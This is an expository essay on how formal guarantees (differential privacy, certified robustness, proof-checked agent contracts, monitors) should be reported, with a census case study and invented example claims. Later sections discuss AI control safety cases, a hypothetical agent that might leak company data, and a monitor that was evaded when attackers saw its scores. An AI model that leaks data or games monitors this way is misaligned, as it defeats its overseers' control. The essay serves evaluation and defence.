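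The Department of Commerce then ended the policy with an administrative order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The order, in force since 4 June 2026, forbids the Bureau to add noise to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead prefer coarsening (publishing less detail) and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), the department allowed no public comment and overrode its agencies' experts. A department spokesperson told reporters that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in the statistics.

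The ban also covers record swapping, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method. The Bureau is leaving the 2020 figures as published, calls the order a positive shift, and promises a trial product in mid-2027 for the 2030 census (Census Bureau, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). In August officials confirmed that they would have to withdraw entire data sets (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, 2026). The Bureau has also indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey (Quinterno, *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, 2026). Abowd expects that most political mapmakers would find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

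The order put accuracy first and rejected noise as a way of protecting people, but it did not refute the theorem or the attack. Coarsening avoids false figures, but the 2010 attack worked on tables that were already aggregated, so the Bureau will have to publish much less detail to stop it.

Differential privacy suited the census well, judged by the five questions. The adversary class includes everyone who sees only the published tables, and the law and access controls let very few people see the raw answers. An attacker could still buy personal data instead, and Nanayakkara and Hullman note that differential privacy adds less protection where data brokers already sell good estimates of the sensitive facts. Differential privacy introduced errors for small areas and reduced trust in the figures, and the Bureau had tested the alternatives. The weak point was the size of ε, which the Bureau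 raised to meet users' demands for accuracy.

### Worst cases and likely cases

A guarantee describes the worst that an adversary in the class can do. Planning for the worst case makes sense when a single failure would be terrible, as in Nanayakkara and Hullman's examples of protecting witnesses and whistle-blowers. It also makes sense when the decision can't be reversed, as with publishing data, or when the attacker sees the defence before choosing how to attack. They suggest that in other cases it is often better to prepare for the most likely outcome. A company that runs a spam filter loses little from one missed message and can retrain the filter the next day.

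Planning for the worst case can favour the option without a proof. In the switching example, the guarantee lowers attackers' success rate to 18 per cent if a fifth of the blocked attackers switch, while the measure that works against all methods lowers it to 40 per cent. If every blocked attacker switches, the rate is 50 per cent with the guarantee and still 40 per cent with the other measure. The cautious choice is then the measure without a proof, because the guarantee bounds the worst case only within its class of attackers.

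Pathiraja and Reiter try to make worst-case planning less rigid by letting a data holder set a different limit for each kind of attacker. In their example, the limits let the odds grow tenfold for an attacker who starts out thinking that people in the dataset are much less likely than others to have the sensitive trait, but only double for one who thinks being in the dataset makes no difference. The data holder works out the ε that each limit allows and uses the smallest.

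### Certifying for a stated domain

Aviation and car safety have long worked with guarantees that hold only under stated conditions. Regulators approve an airliner for certain speeds, weights, altitudes and weather. The flight manual lists these limits, and pilots have to keep to them. The equivalent for automated driving is called an *operational design domain*, which may specify road types, speeds, weather and time of day. For example, the first international rules for automated lane keeping covered speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The system has to hand control back to the driver or stop the car safely when it nears the edge of its domain.

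This practice works because pilots and automated cars can tell when they are about to leave the domain, for example by measuring their speed, and they try to stay inside it. A classifier cannot tell how far an attacker has moved the image it receives, so it has no signal for handing over to a person. Attackers also deliberately look for the limits of a defence, whereas a storm exceeds the limits in a flight manual only by chance.

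Some guarantees for AI systems have limits that the system can check. A payment gate tracks the running total, and a prompt filter can reject messages above a certain length. An operator can treat these limits as an operating domain, with a rule for what the system does when it reaches one. If the system can't check a limit, the operator should assume attackers will cross it.

### From meeting a specification to being safe

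A system can meet its specification and still cause harm. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this in their work on contracts that AI agents cannot break, using the example of a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate, and requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent must supply a proof for every action, and a checker runs the action only if the proof is valid. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but lacks a qualifying rating, the checker blocks the booking.

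The proof covers the records in the system, but whether the family has a good trip depends on several further claims. The spending cap protects them only if the booking tool reports the full price, including fees. The ratings come from a language model that both sides agreed on beforehand, and the contract treats them as true. If the model gives a dirty hotel an 8, the agent can book it without breaking any clause. And if nobody required the hotel to be in the right city, the proof doesn't guarantee that it will be.

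Each of these claims needs its own evidence. An auditor can compare the tool's reported prices with the bank's records, and people can inspect a sample of the rated hotels. Reviewers can look for missing clauses, and reports from earlier trips may reveal some they overlooked. Ciliberto and colleagues make someone responsible for each assumption, so an operator knows whom to ask for evidence before deploying the agent.

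The same applies to the other guarantees. A certified radius shows that small changes to an image do not alter a sign classifier's answer, but whether a car stops at the junction also depends on the camera, the brakes and what the car does when there is no sign. A regulator therefore also needs evidence of how the car behaves on the road.

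## How to report a guarantee

Operators and regulators can look for the missing evidence only if they know what a guarantee leaves out, and most short claims don't include that information. For example, "certifiably robust" omits the radius, and "provably private" omits ε. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a software vendor who promises that differential privacy will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy can't support that promise at any ε above zero, because every such ε allows an attacker's odds to grow by some factor.

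### The parts of a report

A report should state all five parts of a guarantee: the property, the adversary class, the parameter, the confidence and the conditions on the system. It should also state what the theorem does not supply, including which figures come from measurement rather than proof, how the system performed against the strongest attack tried from outside the class, and which changes would invalidate the guarantee.

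| Entry | A misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Property | "Gender removed" sounds as if nobody can recover gender, when the proof concerns linear predictors and convex losses. |
| Adversary class | Users may think that a filter certified against 20 added tokens also covers reworded requests. |
| Parameter and its unit | An ε of 2 for one text sequence looks like an ε of 2 for one person. |
| Confidence | 99.9 per cent for each certificate looks like 99.9 per cent for a whole day's certificates. |
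| Conditions on the system | Readers assume that the program samples batches at random, as the proof requires, when it shuffles them. |
| Proved or measured | A failure rate measured on known jailbreaks passes for part of a theorem. |
| Strongest attack from outside the class, with its result | Readers take silence about such attacks as evidence that they fail. |
| What would void the claim | Operators go on quoting a monitor's miss rate after the agent has changed. |

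Developers can make the entry on attacks misleading by choosing a weak attack. They should therefore state the attacker's method, what she could see, how long she tried and how well she could have done by guessing. Pilgram and colleagues' expert panel agreed that a guessing baseline is needed for membership attacks, where the attacker tries to tell who was in the training data. Researchers often score these attacks by F1, which combines the share of the attacker's "yes" answers that are right with the share of members she finds. If 80 per cent of the people tested were in the data, an attacker who always answers "yes" scores 0.89 without looking at the model. If half of them were, she scores 0.67. Developers should also state when nobody has tried an attack from outside the class.

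It helps to state who checked each condition on the system, and how. If the privacy systems that Mironov broke had come with a note that nobody had checked the rounding, users would at least have known where to look. The events that void a claim should be ones an outsider can notice, such as a new version of the agent or the release of a model's weights.

### Four claims rewritten

The systems and figures in the four statements below are invented. A company that has applied LEACE to the embeddings of job applicants' CVs might advertise "gender removed". It could write instead:

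> *This example is invented.* Men and women have the same average embedding across the 40,000 CVs used to fit the eraser, so on those CVs no linear predictor of gender does better than a constant guess under a convex loss such as log loss. On CVs from 10,000 other people, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.54 and a small neural network had 0.86, so recipients who train their own models can still infer gender. The claim no longer applies if the company changes the embedding model.

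He and colleagues note that a probe's chance-level performance on the fitting data is no evidence about new data, which is why the linear result on other people's CVs matters.

For an image classifier described as "certifiably robust":

> *This example is invented.* The classifier correctly labelled 78 per cent of 2,000 test photographs of road signs, each 224 by 224 pixels. For 61 per cent of the photographs, the label was correct and was also certified, with 99.9 per cent confidence for each, to stay the same under any change of ℓ2 length 0.5 or less. Brightening the whole picture by one level is a larger change than that. When the classifier is in use, a certificate does not show that the label is correct. Stickers on the sign changed the label in 83 of 100 trials. Any change to the classifier or its noise generator voids the certificates.

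For a language model described as "provably private":

> *This example is invented.* The company trained the model on the messages of 2 million users with an ε of 3 and a δ of 10⁻⁸ per user, so access to the model can raise someone's estimate that the data include a particular user from 1 per cent to at most 17 per cent, apart from rare exceptions that δ allows. The proof assumes random batches, which an outside reviewer confirmed in the code. It doesn't cover the stored messages or the public text on which the model first trained. Testers got the model to repeat 14 of 10,000 phone numbers from that public text. Further training on the messages would invalidate the ε of 3.

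For "the monitor catches 99.9%", where a *red team* is a group of testers who play the attacker:

> *This example is invented.* The monitor flagged all 3,000 harmful actions in a random sample of the red team's attempts with version 4 of the agent, so we can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 0.1 per cent of such actions. It also blocked 6 per cent of permitted actions. When the red team could see the monitor's scores, 41 of 200 harmful actions got through. None of these figures applies once the company updates the agent or the monitor.

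The 0.1 per cent in the last statement is a statistical estimate for violations like those in the sample, not a proven limit on an adversary. The 41 successes show that it is a poor guide to how often someone can succeed by choosing violations the monitor is likely to miss.

### Guidelines for privacy claims

The most developed official guidance concerns differential privacy. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) explains how an organisation can judge a vendor's claim. NIST published a draft in December 2023 and the final version in March 2025.

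With the draft, NIST presented a pyramid of things to examine. The top level holds the direct measures of the guarantee, including ε. Factors that can undermine the guarantee, such as poor security, come below it, and underlying factors, such as how the organisation collects the data, are at the bottom. The protection at each level depends on the levels beneath it. In slides on the draft, NIST warns that noise affects small groups more, and that differential privacy does not necessarily protect the stored data if somebody hacks the server. Most of the pyramid therefore consists of what the reporting form lists as conditions on the system, and a vendor who reports only ε omits them.

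Even reporting both ε and δ can mislead readers. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, argue that current practice gives an incomplete picture of the privacy of machine learning. A program that adds Gaussian noise satisfies the definition for infinitely many pairs of ε and δ, with a larger ε for each smaller δ. If two developers choose different values of δ, the system with the smaller reported ε can therefore be the less private one. Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* gives the example of a program with an ε of 6 at a δ of 10⁻⁵, which is less private than one with an ε of 8 at a δ of 10⁻⁹.

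Gomez and colleagues recommend instead reporting μ, the size of one person's effect relative to the noise. One private training run in Kulynych's post has an ε of 8 at a δ of 10⁻⁵ and a μ of 1.57. If an attacker starts with even odds on whether the data include Alice, someone who knows only the ε and δ has to allow for the attacker guessing right 99.97 per cent of the time. The μ implies that no attack can be right more than 78 per cent of the time on average, although a rare output could still make the attacker nearly certain.

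Reporting a single μ works well for private training, which combines many small noisy steps, but it cannot describe the two-coin survey accurately. Gomez and colleagues advise using a single μ only where the fit is close, and Kulynych describes software that measures the fit.

Cyffers defends ε as a standard for communication by comparing it with a classifier's accuracy. Few people can work out what accuracy a task requires, but researchers still report accuracy because it is a useful overall statistic and experts can do the calculation. That is a fair defence of ε in a technical report, but people deciding whether to hand over their data have no expert to consult and need the consequences explained.

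### What people take from a privacy promise

Researchers have tested several ways of reporting a guarantee. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *"I need a better description"*, surveyed 2,424 people. Respondents cared about the kinds of leak that differential privacy limits and were more willing to share information when such leaks were less likely. But the descriptions in use at the time set their expectations haphazardly, and whether those expectations were right depended on the system. For example, a description that leads people to think the data holder never sees their true answers would be right for the two-coin survey but wrong for a hospital that adds noise to a count.

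In *What Are the Chances?* (2023), Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues tested explanations of ε itself on 963 people. Two gave odds, and a third showed examples of noisy results. In the odds explanations, respondents saw how many out of 100 possible results would lead someone to believe a particular thing about them if they took part, and how many if they did not.

The hospital's diabetes count shows what such a statement would look like. Suppose an attacker knows that the true count is 99 without Alice and 100 with her, and takes any published figure above 99.5 as a sign that she has diabetes. With an ε of 1, 30 out of 100 possible figures would make him believe this if her record were absent, and 70 would if it were present. With an ε of 8, the numbers would be 1 and 99, so readers could easily see that the guarantee is weak.

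The explanations that gave odds improved understanding more than either the examples or a standard description that left ε out. People given information about ε were also more willing to share their data than people who read the standard description, though their willingness fell as the protection weakened. So a data holder with a strong guarantee has little reason to fear that reporting ε will put people off, but one with a weak guarantee may well lose participants because they will better understand how weak it is.

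A later study, *Models Matter* (Smart and colleagues, 2024), compared explanations of how differential privacy works with labels that list its consequences in the style of nutrition labels. Explaining the process alone did not give people accurate expectations, but the labels were promising. All three studies used hypothetical situations, so they measure what people say they would share. They also cover only privacy, and people may misread "certified" or "99.9 per cent" in other ways.

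### The register of epsilons

*Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) proposed a public register in which organisations would disclose their choice of ε, their other settings and their reasons. For years the closest equivalent was *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a web page that the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines started in 2021. Its main list includes only projects that have published their parameters and their unit of privacy.

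The start-up Oblivious and OpenDP, an open-source project at Harvard, then launched a working register in September 2025 (OpenDP, *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*). That same month, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025) set out a draft plan for NIST to host the register, and NIST took comments until 5 December. The NIST version was scheduled for about August 2026, according to a February 2026 presentation, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*.

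In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) designed a standard card for registry entries, with three tiers of detail. Tier 1 requires only basic facts such as the product's name, owner and intended use. Tier 2 adds the parameters, the unit of privacy and where noise enters the process. Tier 3 adds whom people have to trust, how the privacy budget accumulates over several releases, how the software works and why the product's owner chose these settings. They filled in cards for 21 deployments from public documents, 10 of them at Tier 3. A separate review had found at least 42 deployments described in papers or blog posts.

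They then watched 16 practitioners use a prototype. When judging whether a deployment was good, most participants considered ε only together with its unit. One explained that if the unit is everything a user does in a day, the guarantee becomes vacuous against someone who can watch that user for long enough. Several asked first whether the data product was worth having. Others wanted to know how accurate the published results were, information that most cards left out.

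Participants were enthusiastic, but most were experts, 14 with doctorates, and the researchers had recruited them through professional contacts. Practitioners also thought organisations might hesitate because of the effort and the risk of making their choices public. The card has no separate field for attack results, although its Tier 3 section on reasons includes how the owner verified the process. Adding such a field would let readers compare proved budgets with measured leakage across deployments.

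### Robustness claims and safety cases

Guidelines as detailed as NIST's don't seem to exist for certified radii. Cullen and colleagues recommend that every robustness claim specify a threat model, a bound on the change to the input and the kind of data tested. They also want developers to put the radius in context. A radius of 2 around an image may include all the other images in one dataset and none in another, so a user can learn little about the risk from the number alone. A developer could also report the typical distance from a test image to the nearest one with a different label.

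Cullen and colleagues also ask for reports of computing time, memory use and how far the work can be split between machines. VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, shows that computing demands can be compared, since it runs the entrants with shared code in prescribed computing environments. It does not cover randomised smoothing or Lipschitz methods, so a buyer still has no common test for choosing between families of methods.

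A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive information. In this outline, a red team builds models that try to leak data in a copy of the working environment, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop them.

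The argument then depends on three claims. The red team must have brought out the model's full ability to leak data, the safeguards must work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the company must predict the real leak rate cautiously from the test results. Any of these claims can be false even if the test measured the leak rate correctly. For example, if the red team had a week and the agent has a year, the first claim is doubtful no matter how few leaks the test found.

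A proved guarantee can replace the measurement for part of such a case. A company might prove that messages can leave its network only through a gate, and then need the red team only for the messages that the gate allows. The reporting form shows a reviewer which part of the case the proof covers and which part needs other support. If a certificate omitted its adversary class and conditions, the reviewer would have to guess.

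### The case against full disclosure

Publishing the settings doesn't weaken most of these guarantees against attackers inside the class, because the guarantees already assume that those attackers know the method fully. The exceptions are guarantees that depend on attackers not knowing something, such as one for attackers who have never seen a monitor's scores. Certificates for individual inputs can also guide an attack in a way that averages over a test set don't.

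The strongest attack from outside the class is harder to publish safely, because it may still work. A developer can report the kind of attack and its success rate but withhold the instructions until the weakness is fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they withheld the details of weaknesses they had found in cryptography, which left operators unsure whether their own systems were affected. For a deployed monitor, a sentence such as "41 of 200 harmful actions got through when the attacker saw the scores" contains most of the information a buyer needs, and a capable attacker would probably have guessed that seeing the scores helps.

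Openness can also make a careful organisation look worse than a careless one. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that this happened to the US Census Bureau. The errors in the 2020 figures were larger than those of 2010 and far more visible, so demographers could no longer ignore the noise in their data, and many people were angry. A developer who reports a successful sticker attack takes a similar risk if competitors report nothing. Buyers and regulators can reduce that risk by requiring the same entries from everyone.

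The remaining objection is that eight entries are too many for most readers. Giving the public a short summary and specialists the full form, as the register does with its tiers, answers much of this objection. But people will often quote only the summary, so its contents matter. Readers of a Tier 1 entry can learn that a product uses differential privacy without learning ε or the unit, and a company could use such an entry as the kind of advertising the register was meant to discourage.

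The shortest layer should therefore include the guarantee's main limit. For the invented sign classifier, it could read: "Invisible changes to a picture will not alter most of the classifier's correct answers, but a sticker on the sign usually will."
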